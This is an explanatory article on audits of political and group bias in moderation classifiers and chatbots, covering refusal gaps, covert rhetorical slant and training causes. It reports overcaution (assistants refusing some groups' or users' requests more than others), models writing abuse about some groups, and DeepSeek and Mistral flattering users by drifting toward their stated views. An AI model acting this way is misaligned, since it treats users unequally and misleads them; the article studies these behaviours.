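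The scores exaggerate some disagreements and hide others, because the systems use different scales. From their data, the researchers infer that OpenAI's endpoint flags text scoring above about 0.40 and Mistral's flags text scoring above 0.629. The general-purpose models didn't have fixed thresholds. Mistral Large, for example, flagged sentences about Christians and "woke people" at a score of about 0.4, but sentences about Asians only at about 0.5. It also often refused to score sentences containing slurs, so its results should be treated with more caution.

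The choice of prompt doesn't explain the disagreement. The researchers tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, and each general-purpose model answered very consistently across all ten but still disagreed with the others. The paper *xList-Hate* (2026) also concludes from earlier comparisons that language models don't apply a single, stable notion of hate speech.

When the systems disagree, some of them must be wrong under any one standard, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The sentences had no human labels, and the correct verdict surely depends on the group. The list of groups includes Nazis and Ku Klux Klan members, and few people would call it hate speech to say that all Nazis are evil. The researchers are now comparing the systems with people's judgements, according to the Annenberg School for Communication.

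They also tested sentences about Democrats, Republicans, liberals and conservatives, but their article doesn't compare the parties. Across all seven systems, hostile sentences about ideological groups scored an average of 0.557, compared with 0.737 for religious groups and 0.822 for sexual orientations. The ideological average combines left and right, so it can't show whether the systems favour one side. Mistral's endpoint gave praise of Republicans an average score of over 0.1, which is the closest the article comes to a partisan result, but that was close to its average for positive sentences in general and far below its threshold for a flag.

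The clearest political differences between the systems were in how they scored praise. Mistral's endpoint scored praise of Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.03. Mistral's endpoint gave praise of "alt-right members" an average score of 0.957, and GPT-4o gave it 0. High scores could be sensible for praise of a violent organisation, but "alt-right" is a looser label, and some sites would want to let people defend the alt-right.

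Several of these systems have changed since the audits. Hartmann and colleagues tested an OpenAI model that predates the one introduced in September 2024, while Fasching and Lelkes tested the newer one. Reclaimed slurs were a noticeable source of the older model's wrong flags, but the newer model gave very low scores, 0.02 to 0.14, to sentences that praised Black people while using a racial slur for them. The two audits used different sentences, so this is only a hint of improvement. Newer models have succeeded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and Perspective, which had few wrong flags on neutral mentions of groups, closes at the end of 2026. Sites that relied on Perspective will have to replace it, which may change which groups' posts they block.

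### Targets and speakers

A classifier that reacts to a group's name will also react to posts by members writing about their own group. People who rank groups by how well a classifier protects them usually think of the groups only as targets of abuse.

Suppose a site blocks everything that scores above 0.5, and the word "gay" adds 0.24 to a score, as it did on average in the paired test. An insult that scores 0.30 about straight people scores 0.54 about gay people, so the site blocks only the second version. This gives gay people more protection as targets of insults. But the site also blocks a gay man's post about being bullied at school if the same post with "straight" in place of "gay" would score 0.30. An insult that uses a coded phrase instead of the word "gay" doesn't get the extra 0.24, so it may stay up.

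The same classifier could therefore be especially likely to flag insults about gay people, block their harmless posts, and miss coded hate against them. There is some evidence for all three. Insults about gay people had the third-highest average score in Rozado's test, "gay" was one of the words that most often caused wrong flags, and Hartmann and colleagues found that services were especially likely to miss coded hate against LGBTQIA+ people. Someone who saw only Rozado's ranking would think that classifiers treated gay people better than most other groups.

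The evidence about speakers is indirect, because none of the audits had data on who wrote the texts. Counter-speech and reclaimed slurs often come from members of the group concerned, but other people can write them too. Hartmann and colleagues also attributed 1 to 7 percent of wrong flags to dialects such as African American English, and a text's dialect is stronger evidence of who wrote it than a group's name in the text. A better test would collect acceptable posts from people who stated their identity and compare how often each classifier flagged each group's posts.

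The same problem affects claims about parties. A classifier that gives higher scores to insults about Democrats, as Rozado found, may protect Democrats from abuse but also block more of their own posts that mention the party. Checking this would require comparing the parties on acceptable posts, and none of the three audits reports that comparison.

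## Whether assistants refuse or help unequally

Unlike a classifier, which labels existing text, an assistant writes text or refuses to. A complaint that an assistant refuses unequally may mean that its refusals depend on the group a request is about, the side the request takes, or who is asking. Each possibility needs its own test, because an assistant could write equally good speeches for both parties and still refuse conservative users more often than liberal ones.

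### Requests about a group

In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) studied requests that an assistant should refuse no matter which group they name. They adapted 800 harmful requests from an existing dataset, such as one for a blog post arguing that a group doesn't deserve education or health care. They put each of 41 groups into every request and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

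Each response was classed as a refusal, compliance or a partial refusal, in which the model did what the user asked but added a warning. In one partial refusal, the model said its arguments had no basis in evidence and then gave reasons why Canadians shouldn't hold important jobs at technology companies.

| Attribute | Most often refused | Least often refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Transgender men and women | Men and women |
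| Religion | Jews and Muslims | Taoists, followed by Christians and atheists |
| Nationality | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians and French people |
| Sexual orientation | Varies by model | Heterosexual people |

These patterns mostly held for all three models, but each model also refused often when requests named certain other groups. For example, GPT-4o often refused requests that named Chinese people or Iranians, and Llama often refused those that named Ethiopians or Congolese people.

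GPT-4o was the exception on gender, where the differences could have been due to chance (p = 0.087). But the chi-square test behind that figure ignores that every group appeared in the same 800 requests. Ignoring this pairing usually makes a real difference harder to detect, so the result is weak evidence that GPT-4o treated the genders alike.

Since every request was harmful, a low refusal rate means poor protection for the group targeted. The models were more willing to write abuse about men, Christians and Americans than about transgender people, Jews and Mexicans. A rule against attacking people for their religion can't explain the difference between Christians and Jews, because it covers both equally. A developer might defend extra caution about groups that are attacked more often, but that doesn't justify helping with abuse of other groups.

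The researchers also combined identities, as in "Mexican men". When they paired an often-refused group with a rarely refused one, the models refused about as often as for the often-refused group alone. The models may therefore have been reacting to certain words wherever they appeared, as the moderation classifiers did.

Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, provide stronger evidence that a prompt's wording affects refusals. They combined 50 unfinished sentences, such as "A [group] is known for...", with the names of social groups to make 4,900 prompts. They machine-translated these into Swahili and gave both versions to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.2 refused 169 prompts in English and none in Swahili, while Gemini refused none in either language.

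Race and ethnicity accounted for 104 of the 169 refusals. The paper reports GPT-5.2's refusal rate as 17.8 percent for "Black person", 11.8 percent for "Asian person" and 8.9 percent for "Jewish person", but these figures are probably shares of all 169 refusals. They match 30, 20 and 15 refusals, and none is a multiple of 2 percent, as a refusal rate would have to be if each group appeared once in each of the 50 sentences. If they are shares, GPT-5.2 refused 60 percent of the English prompts about a Black person, 40 percent about an Asian person and 30 percent about a Jewish person.

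Zhang and colleagues call these "false refusals" because they consider the prompts harmless. The label is debatable, since a sentence that begins "A Black person is known for" invites a stereotype. Their LLM judge found stereotypes in 43.4 percent of GPT-5.2's English responses. Refusing such a prompt may be sensible, but it is hard to justify the same model completing it in Swahili.

Native speakers found systematic errors in the translations, including wrong names for some groups. A model might not react to a name it didn't recognise, but this is unlikely to explain why refusals fell from 169 to zero. Language can also affect whether a model answers political questions. Timoneda cites a 2025 study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19 percent in English. A refusal gap measured in English may therefore be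 larger, smaller or absent in another language.

### Requests that take a side

Most political requests aren't abusive. An assistant asked for a persuasive essay on health care should write one whichever party's policy it defends. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of whether assistants do this. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests, with each pair approaching the same subject from opposing political perspectives. The pairs cover 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including formal essays, stories and jokes.

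Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the two responses in each pair and judged whether they were even-handed, meaning similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would count as uneven. It also recorded refusals and whether each response acknowledged opposing views.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 percent for Grok 4, 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 percent for GPT-5 and 66 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic considers the top four scores similar.

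Anthropic produced these figures itself and chose the prompts, the standard and the judge. It tested Claude with the system prompt from the Claude app, which it had recently updated to call for even-handedness, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini with no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the results. Still, two competitors scored higher than Claude, and GPT-5 agreed with Claude's verdict on 92 percent of the pairs it checked, compared with 85 percent agreement among human raters in a similar evaluation.

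The refusal rates were low, at 3 percent for Sonnet 4.5, 5 percent for Opus 4.1 and 9 percent for Llama 4. These rates combine both sides, so they don't show whether a model refused one side more, but they limit how large the gap could be. If half the requests come from each side, an overall rate of 3 percent allows a gap of at most 6 percentage points, with 6 percent refused on one side and none on the other. Llama's rate would allow a gap of up to 18 points.

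For its October 2025 evaluation, which produced the 0.01 percent figure discussed earlier, OpenAI wrote its prompts in five versions with different political slants, according to Timoneda. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* that OpenAI scored each response separately on five kinds of bias and didn't measure whether opposing requests got equally helpful answers. An assistant could do well on such a test while giving one side a full, fair answer and the other a short, fair one.

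### Equal help and unequal rhetoric

Phan and colleagues, mostly at the Center for AI Safety, argue that assistants can also favour a side through tone and emphasis. A writer can say that a speech was well received although it contained controversial claims, or that it contained controversial claims although it was well received. The facts are the same, but the first version is kinder to the speaker. When a model consistently favours one side in this way, the researchers call it "covert political bias". They regard it as a form of manipulation that users will rarely notice, because each answer may look reasonable by itself.

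Their main example comes from GPT-5.5. When they asked it to criticise Christianity, it listed harms such as colonialism, persecution and sexual shame, and attributed most of them to the religion and its institutions. When asked to do the same for Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and instead criticised particular laws, governments and extremist movements. It also used more words to distinguish Islam's ideas from its followers.

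To find out how common this is, they built 50 pairs of subjects that play similar roles on opposite sides of American politics. These include socialism and capitalism, Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, and gun control and Second Amendment rights. They used a variety of prompts to ask each model to argue for and against both subjects in a pair, and had GPT-5.5 score the responses in two ways.

For *sentiment consistency*, the judge checks the two responses together for 38 techniques, such as selective caveats and loaded words, and grades the pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. The researchers average these grades into a percentage. For *helpfulness consistency*, the judge grades each response separately as helpful, partially helpful or unhelpful, and the researchers average those grades too.

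They also ran Anthropic's public set of paired requests on some of the models. The table gives all three scores as percentages, with a dash where there is no even-handedness score.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Even-handedness (Anthropic's pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4 | 87.6 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 | 72.8 | 91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 76.3 | 90 |
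| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2 | 78.8 | 82 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1 | 82.9 | – |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2 | 71.5 | 53 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9 | 51.6 | 82 |

Qwen3-14B is a small open model that the researchers later retrained, which raised all three of its scores.

GPT-5.5 scores 90 percent for even-handedness but only 38.0 percent for sentiment consistency, mainly because the two tests measure different things. Suppose it writes two equally long and well-argued essays but ends only one with a warning that critics disagree. The essays offer comparable help, so they could pass Anthropic's even-handedness test, but the sentiment judge would mark them down for the one-sided warning. Anthropic anticipated this problem when it designed its test, writing that the more dimensions a test covers, the less likely any model is to count as even-handed.

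Anthropic's paired requests approach one topic from two sides, while many of the pairs in Phan and colleagues' test name two different people or things. Obama and Reagan made different decisions in office, so accurate criticism of one won't match accurate criticism of the other, and the judge may mark some of that difference as bias. Even a careful human writer would probably score below 100 percent on the same pairs, so it would help to know what that score would be.

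Very different behaviour can also produce a score of 38.0 percent. If the three grades count as 100, 50 and 0, a model could score 38 by showing no bias in 38 percent of pairs and frequent bias in the rest. It could also score 38 by showing bias in every pair, slight in 76 percent and frequent in 24 percent.

GPT-5.5 judged its own answers here, but any bias in its own favor would have raised its score, so that can't explain the low result. The researchers report that the models ranked in the same order with other judges.

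The name "helpfulness consistency" is misleading because the score doesn't compare how much a model helps each side. With the same grades of 100, 50 and 0, a model that gives full help with every left-wing request and none with any right-wing request would score 50 percent. So would a model that gives partial help with everything, even though only the second treats the sides equally. GPT-5.5's 76.3 percent therefore means it was fairly helpful on average. To find out whether it helped both sides equally, the researchers would need to average its grades for left-wing and right-wing requests separately and compare them.

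The helpfulness score is still useful as a check on excessive caution. A model that hedged every answer would do well on sentiment consistency because it treated both sides alike, but it wouldn't help users much. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, sentiment consistency rose and helpfulness fell by about the same amount.

None of the three scores shows which side a model favoured. A model that was more positive toward the left in every pair could get the same sentiment score as one that was more positive toward the left in half the pairs and toward the right in the other half. Comparing scores from separate runs of the same test is also risky. Grok 4 scored 96 percent for even-handedness in Anthropic's run and Grok 4.3 scored 53 percent in this one, but the runs used different judges as well as different versions of Grok.

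### Users with different politics

In all of these tests, the model has no information about the user. Timoneda instead kept the question the same and varied the user's politics across 7,500 conversations with six systems. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a harmless comparison, whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

Each scripted user sent seven messages greeting the assistant, explaining why the topic was on their mind and describing their views. On abortion, the user held one of five views, ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The user then asked, "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. In a sixth condition, the user asked the question without revealing anything first. Timoneda ran every combination 50 times, through APIs or on local copies of the models rather than in the consumer apps.

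Two LLM judges used Timoneda's broad rule to decide whether each answer was a refusal, and scored the non-refusals on the 0-to-10 scale, where 10 means legal in all cases.

| System | Abortion answers refused | Refused more often | Average position, lowest to highest by type of user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | Conservatives, by 13 points | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | Conservatives, by 13 points | 0.1 to 8.2 |
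| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | Conservatives, by 24 points | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | Neither | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Liberals, by 24 points | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | Neither | – |

The third column shows the gaps between strongly conservative and strongly liberal users implied by Timoneda's straight-line estimates. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Mistral were more likely to answer liberals, and Claude was more likely to answer conservatives, so the models did not all refuse the same side more often.

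A straight line describes Claude's behaviour badly, because nearly all of the difference comes from one type of user. Claude took a position in 48 of 139 answers to strongly conservative users, or 35 percent, and in at most 5 percent of its answers to any other type. (Timoneda collected 150 answers for each type but dropped those on which the judges disagreed.)

Strongly conservative users were more likely to learn Claude's position on abortion, but some of the 48 answers supported the user's view and others opposed it. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that Claude favours conservatives on the subject. Anthropic says it has trained Claude to describe different perspectives on subjects such as abortion without taking sides, so by Anthropic's own standard the refusals are correct and the 48 answers are lapses.

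Claude refused only 3 to 5 percent of requests in Anthropic's test but 92 percent in Timoneda's. The models were different versions, but the more important difference is what counted as a refusal. Anthropic mostly requested help with a task and counted a response as a refusal if Claude declined to help. Timoneda's users asked for a verdict, and a thorough account of both sides counted as a refusal. Claude can be willing to write an essay for either side but unwilling to say which side is right.

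The gaps also changed with the topic. Claude refused 96 percent of the time on Catalan independence, but no more often for one side than the other. Grok had no gap on abortion, but it refused strong supporters of Catalan independence about 52 percentage points more often than strong supporters of Spanish unity, according to a linear estimate.

On climate change, five of the six systems almost never refused. Gemma, the sixth, took a position in only 52 and 58 percent of its answers to the two sceptical types of user, compared with at least 96 percent for every other type. The positions it did take with sceptics mostly agreed with the scientific consensus, so sceptics were the least likely to get an answer from Gemma that supported it. All six systems condemned Nazism, whether the user was sympathetic to it or neutral.

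An assistant can also express an opinion before refusing to give one. In an exploratory analysis, Timoneda had the judges score the replies each system gave while users were still describing their views on abortion. DeepSeek and Mistral increasingly agreed with the user. By the last of these replies, DeepSeek averaged 2.9 with strongly conservative users and 6.9 with strongly liberal ones. It then refused to answer most of the direct questions. A study that recorded only those refusals would have missed the opinions DeepSeek had already given users.

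### Refusals as missing answers or as centrism

Researchers calculating an assistant's average political position can leave out refusals or score them at the midpoint on the grounds that an assistant that takes no side is neutral.

Suppose an assistant refuses 80 percent of the time whoever is asking. When it does answer, it tells conservatives that abortion should be illegal in all cases (0) and gives liberals an 8. If a researcher leaves out the refusals, the two groups' averages are 0 and 8, so the assistant seems to tell users what they want to hear. If the researcher scores refusals at 5, the averages become

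$$0.2\times 0+0.8\times 5=4.0\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2\times 8+0.8\times 5=5.6.$$

Both are now close to the middle, and the gap has shrunk from 8 points to 1.6. Both gaps are calculated correctly, but the 8-point gap covers only the answers that contain an opinion, while the 1.6-point gap also counts the four in five responses that gave no opinion as moderate.

The treatment of refusals changed the results for DeepSeek and Grok. When Timoneda scored refusals as 5, both models looked fairly moderate on abortion. When he excluded refusals, DeepSeek almost completely opposed abortion when answering strong conservatives and supported it when answering everyone else, while Grok leaned against abortion with all types of user.

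Leaving refusals out can also skew the results, because the people who got an answer may not be comparable. If an assistant answers conservatives only when their conversations go a certain way, the difference between its answers to conservatives and liberals may partly reflect how those conversations went. Timoneda checked how much this could matter by scoring every refusal at whichever end of the scale would most weaken the result. GPT-5.5's tendency to move towards the user on abortion held up under this check because the model rarely refused. The same tendency in Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral did not hold up, because each had refused at least three-quarters of the time.

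That test is extremely strict, because it assumes that all the missing answers would have been as extreme as possible in the direction least favorable to the finding. A less strict test assumes only that identity affects the chance of an answer in one direction, making an answer more likely for some users without making it less likely for others. Under that assumption, the abortion results held for every system that answered at all except Claude. The claim that GPT-5.5 adapts its position on abortion is therefore secure, while the similar claims about Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral depend on this assumption, which is reasonable.

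The safest way to report such results is to give the refusal rate for each type of user and the average position among actual answers separately.

### Refusals by user biography

Timoneda's users revealed their politics gradually. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues instead stated the user's politics outright in a short biography, then gave the model a survey question to answer with a rating from 1 to 5. Five of the models they tested refused at least 1 percent of these prompts on the first attempt, and three of those five refused liberal and conservative users at clearly different rates.

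| Model | Liberal user | Neutral user | Conservative user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 33.3% | 34.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.1% | 7.0% | 13.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.2% | 11.9% | 25.5% |

All three models refused conservatives most often. Llama 4 Scout had the largest ratio, refusing conservatives 4.4 times as often as liberals, but Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused liberals and conservatives more often than neutral users, so it seems to have become more cautious whenever the biography mentioned political views, especially conservative ones.

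Timoneda found the opposite for Claude Opus 4.8, which was more willing to answer strong conservatives. Both results may be right, because the studies tested different Claude models on different tasks. One asked for a verdict at the end of a conversation about abortion, and the other asked for numerical answers to survey questions on many topics. Together, the results rule out any general claim that Claude refuses conservatives more, or less, than liberals.

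The race given in the biographies also affected refusals. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 percent of prompts from users described as Indigenous, compared with 25 to 31 percent for every other race. Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 5.5 refused white users most, at 11.9 and 22.0 percent. A newer model in the same family can therefore differ in which race it refuses most, even if its political gap is in the same direction.

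The gap for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also depends on how refusal is defined. The model refused only 5.4 percent of the biography prompts on the first attempt, with no large gap between types of user. But even after repeated attempts, it gave a usable rating for only 59 percent of them. Responses without a usable rating were more common for conservative users (47 percent) than for liberal ones (37 percent), and most were overviews of the issue that never stated a rating. Counting only explicit refusals would therefore show little difference, while Timoneda's rule would give a gap of about 10 points.

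### Why a pair of screenshots shows little

Most users never see how an assistant answers other people, so screenshots are often their only comparison. A typical pair of screenshots shows an assistant refusing to praise one politician and then praising a rival. Screenshots of GPT-5.5's answers about Christianity and Islam would be very persuasive.

Assistants don't always respond to the same request in the same way, so a single comparison can suggest bias where there is none. Suppose an assistant refuses 10 percent of requests to praise each of two politicians, without favouring either. A user who tries both requests once has a 9 percent chance (0.1 × 0.9) of seeing it refuse to praise the first politician and praise the second, and the same chance of seeing the reverse. If 1,000 people try, about 90 will see apparent bias against the first politician and about 90 against the second. Both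 groups can post genuine screenshots, while people who got two ordinary answers have no apparent bias to post about.

An assistant that refuses about half the time is even more likely to treat identical requests differently. If Claude has a 35 percent chance of answering a strongly conservative user's question about abortion, there is a 46 percent chance (2 × 0.35 × 0.65) that it will answer one of two such users and refuse the other, even if they send the same messages.

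Some models answer the same question less consistently than others. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked each question five times. When the questions contained loaded premises and the models answered in their own words, Qwen 3.6 27B gave answers on both sides of the issue for 17.4 percent of questions, compared with 1.3 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5.

A screenshot may also leave out the cause of the difference. In Timoneda's experiment, every user ended by asking the same question about abortion, and whether they got an answer depended partly on what they had said before. Two of those conversations would look like unequal treatment of identical requests if the screenshots showed only the last exchange. Saved memories and custom instructions can have a similar effect without appearing on the screen.

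A striking pair of responses is still a good reason to run a proper test. Someone who suspects bias could send each version of the prompt 20 times in fresh conversations with memory switched off, and publish all 40 responses. If the assistant refused one version 18 times and the other twice, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. That would establish a gap for those two prompts, and the next step would be to try other politicians and wordings.

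## Whether the gaps come from data, training or deliberate policy

A well-run test can show that an assistant treats two sides differently, but not why, and the right remedy depends on the cause. If the model favors one side because of its training text, its developer may welcome a fix. If the developer wanted the bias, better engineering won't remove it, and critics would have to rely on disclosure rules, competition or public pressure.

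A gap could come from pretraining text (the writing a model first learns to predict words from), from the people who rate the model's answers, from the developer's written rules, or from filters added to the finished model. To isolate one cause, a researcher has to change it and keep the others the same. Outsiders can sometimes do that with open models but rarely with ChatGPT, Claude or Grok.

### Pretraining text

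Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, ran this experiment on RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small models from 2019. They trained copies of each model further on left-wing, centrist or right-wing text from either news sites or Reddit forums. They then placed each copy on the Political Compass, whose two axes run from −10 to 10.

The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. Left-wing Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (authoritarian) to −3.03 (libertarian). Most shifts were much smaller. News articles changed RoBERTa's social score by an average of 0.64, and training for longer on more text didn't push the models to the extremes.

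The researchers also trained four of the RoBERTa copies to detect hate speech, using the same labelled examples, so only the partisan text differed. The table gives each detector's score out of 100 on hate speech aimed at four groups.

| Extra training text | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | White people | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 85.6 |
| Left-wing Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 85.1 | 86.2 |
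| Right-wing news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Right-wing Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

The detectors trained on left-wing text were better at catching hate against Black and LGBTQ+ people. Feng and colleagues conclude that right-wing text helped detect hate against white people and men, but right-wing Reddit posts produced the worst result for men. The differences are only a few points, but pretraining text can evidently make a moderation classifier's mistakes uneven without anyone writing an unfair rule.

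The experiment doesn't show whether ordinary pretraining text leans left or right. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined this in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, using language models to classify documents sampled from the training collections of three open models. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection. In the main pretraining collection for the Olmo 3 model, 3.84 percent of documents leaned left and 2.17 percent leaned right.

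The researchers also compared the pretraining text with the models' answers on eight policy issues. The models tended to support the policies that the text supported, with a correlation of 0.88, and most models already showed this pattern after pretraining alone. With only eight issues, the usual approximation gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.46 to 0.98 for the correlation. The stances in the different pretraining collections were also very similar, so the researchers couldn't check whether a model trained on differently slanted text would answer differently.

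The examples Olmo 3's developer used after pretraining to teach the model to follow instructions contained 6.28 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, compared with 1.77 in the main pretraining collection. A political lean attributed to "the data" may therefore come from a much smaller set of examples that the developer selected.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that post-training, the work a developer does to turn a text predictor into an assistant, matters more, at least for attitudes to countries. They compared seven models before and after post-training. They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and asked which had acted less justifiably, so that a tendency to pick the first country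 or the aggressor wouldn't look like a national preference.

Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China, although it had been trained mainly on Chinese text. After post-training, it favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. Six of the seven models shifted in the direction the researchers associated with the developer's home country or region, which for Western companies meant against China. That count could easily be due to chance (p = 0.125), though a test that also used the size of the shifts gave p = 0.032.

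The two studies can both be right, because attitudes to China may come from a different stage of training than attitudes to welfare or migration. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that a model may have preferences before post-training that their questions don't bring out. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tracked bias more generally through the training stages of Olmo 3. It found some bias after pretraining and roughly twice as much after the first round of post-training.

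### Human ratings

Because people can't rate every answer a model gives during training, companies use people's rankings to train a reward model, which predicts which answers the raters would prefer. They then adjust the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. According to Timoneda, people ranked four to nine answers to each prompt for an early OpenAI assistant, and the reward model learned from about 33,000 prompts.

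The cleanest way to test the raters' influence would be to have conservatives and liberals rank the same answers under the same instructions, then train two otherwise identical models, one on each group's rankings. None of these studies did that. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's models moved left after training on human feedback, but OpenAI may have changed other things at the same time.

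Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. Three existing reward models, all trained on human preferences, gave the left-leaning statements higher average scores.

The raters' politics could explain that result, so the researchers trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones, a task in which political taste should have been irrelevant. They used four datasets: scientific facts, facts from Wikipedia, questions designed to draw out falsehoods, and obvious facts about the world. They trained three sizes of model on each dataset, and 11 of the 12 resulting models still favoured the left-leaning statements.

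Fulay and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the lean. The first was political content in the datasets, which made up about 2 percent of one and less than 1 percent of the others. The lean remained after they removed it. The second was that false statements and right-leaning statements might share a style, such as more frequent use of "not". To test this, they trained a much simpler model that could learn only from short runs of words. Style seemed to explain the lean for the dataset of obvious facts but not for the other three.

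Another possibility is that the left-leaning statements were more accurate. If so, the lean should have been especially strong on climate change, where the scientific evidence favours one side. But in the reward models trained on facts, the lean on climate change was unremarkable. It was strongest on labour unions and reversed on taxation and the death penalty. GPT-3.5 may also have written the left-leaning statements more persuasively. The researchers do not settle where the lean came from, but their result shows that a reward model can lean left without left-leaning raters.

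Later work on reward models is divided on whether their preferences come mainly from pretraining or from human rankings. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) found that base models with different initial preferences ended up with similar ones after training on the same kind of human rankings, which suggests that the rankings were the main cause. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) takes the opposite position in its title. The 2025 study wasn't about party politics, so it doesn't settle where the lean in Fulay and colleagues' models came from.

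### Written rules

Raters follow instructions, so their rankings partly reflect the developer's written rules. Some companies also use language models as raters, which adds a step between the rules and the assistant's behaviour. A researcher could isolate the effect of the rules by giving the same raters two versions of them, but only a developer could do this with a commercial assistant.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish versions of their rules. OpenAI's includes the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits". But Timoneda notes that neither OpenAI's document nor Anthropic's post on even-handedness covers how an assistant should treat a user whose politics it has inferred. So we can't tell from the published rules whether either company wanted its assistant to answer liberals and conservatives at different rates.

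Answers to Timoneda's question about pineapple on pizza give some indirect evidence of a policy. Google's Gemma, which refused every direct question about abortion, took a position in 73 percent of its answers about pizza and usually moved towards the user's taste. Gemma can evidently give an opinion, so inability doesn't explain its refusals on abortion. It could have learned to refuse from a written rule or from raters who disliked opinions on abortion.

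Some rules come from governments, such as the Chinese regulations that require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". These regulations alone may not explain Qwen's strong preference for China, because the assistants from the other three Chinese companies in Bladon and Bent's study ended up close to neutral or mildly against China. The companies may have applied the regulations differently, or Qwen's preference may have another source.

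### Filters

Filters and system prompts should be the easiest causes to isolate, because a developer can switch them off and rerun the same model. Outsiders can add a published system prompt to a model, as Phan and colleagues did with Claude, but they can't remove hidden text like the kind Convovo found in its requests to Grok.

A moderation classifier has its own pretraining text, human labels and written rules, so tracing a gap to a filter doesn't show whether data, training or policy caused it. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes one such filter, built by OpenAI, in unusual detail. Early versions classified the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. They could also flag "all immigrants.", probably because 17 of the 21 training examples containing that phrase were hateful.

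The researchers looked for such problems by taking texts that the classifier had flagged and removing words one at a time while its score stayed above 0.8. This cut the average text from 722 characters to 16 and revealed which words the score depended on. They judged about 97 percent of the fragments to be unsafe and looked through the rest for mistakes.

They then added 69,000 synthetic examples, including the template sentences that insulted either a demographic group (hateful) or an object (harmless). They wanted to teach the classifier that neither an insulting adjective nor a word such as "black" is enough to make a sentence hateful.

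The examples raised the classifier's score for detecting hate from 0.417 to 0.551, on a scale where 1 is perfect. That score combines missed hate with wrong flags, so it doesn't show how much wrong flags on group names fell. Another 60,000 labelled examples from OpenAI's real traffic raised it to 0.843. The researchers acknowledged that they hadn't eliminated the bias and that the word "gay" could still raise a text's hate score. Part of the reason may be that none of the sentences they describe mentions a group harmlessly.

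In UnHerd (2022), Brian Chau cited the same synthetic sentences as evidence of deliberate policy. He argued that OpenAI's filter would probably classify unwelcome statistics about groups as hate. But he found no overt partisans among the paper's authors and blamed outside organisations and discrimination law. OpenAI's labelling rules classed neutral statements about a group as acceptable, which counts against part of his argument.

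Chau was right that OpenAI chose some of the filter's unequal treatment. It decided that calling a demographic group selfish was hateful but calling a blanket selfish was not. But it tried to stop the classifier from flagging "black women." One classifier can therefore have both gaps its developer wanted and gaps its developer regards as errors.

### Two versions of Grok

A change between two versions of a product can look like a deliberate decision. Timoneda ran the same scripted abortion conversations on Grok 3 in February 2026 and on Grok 4.3 in July. A single LLM judge scored both sets on his 0-to-10 scale, where 10 means abortion should be legal in all cases.

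| | Grok 3 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Position given to strongly liberal users | 9.2 | 3.9 to 4.7, depending on the turn |
| Position given to moderately conservative users | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Position given to strongly conservative users | 0 (two answers) | 0.8 |
| Average with refusals scored as 5 | 5.10 | 4.72 |

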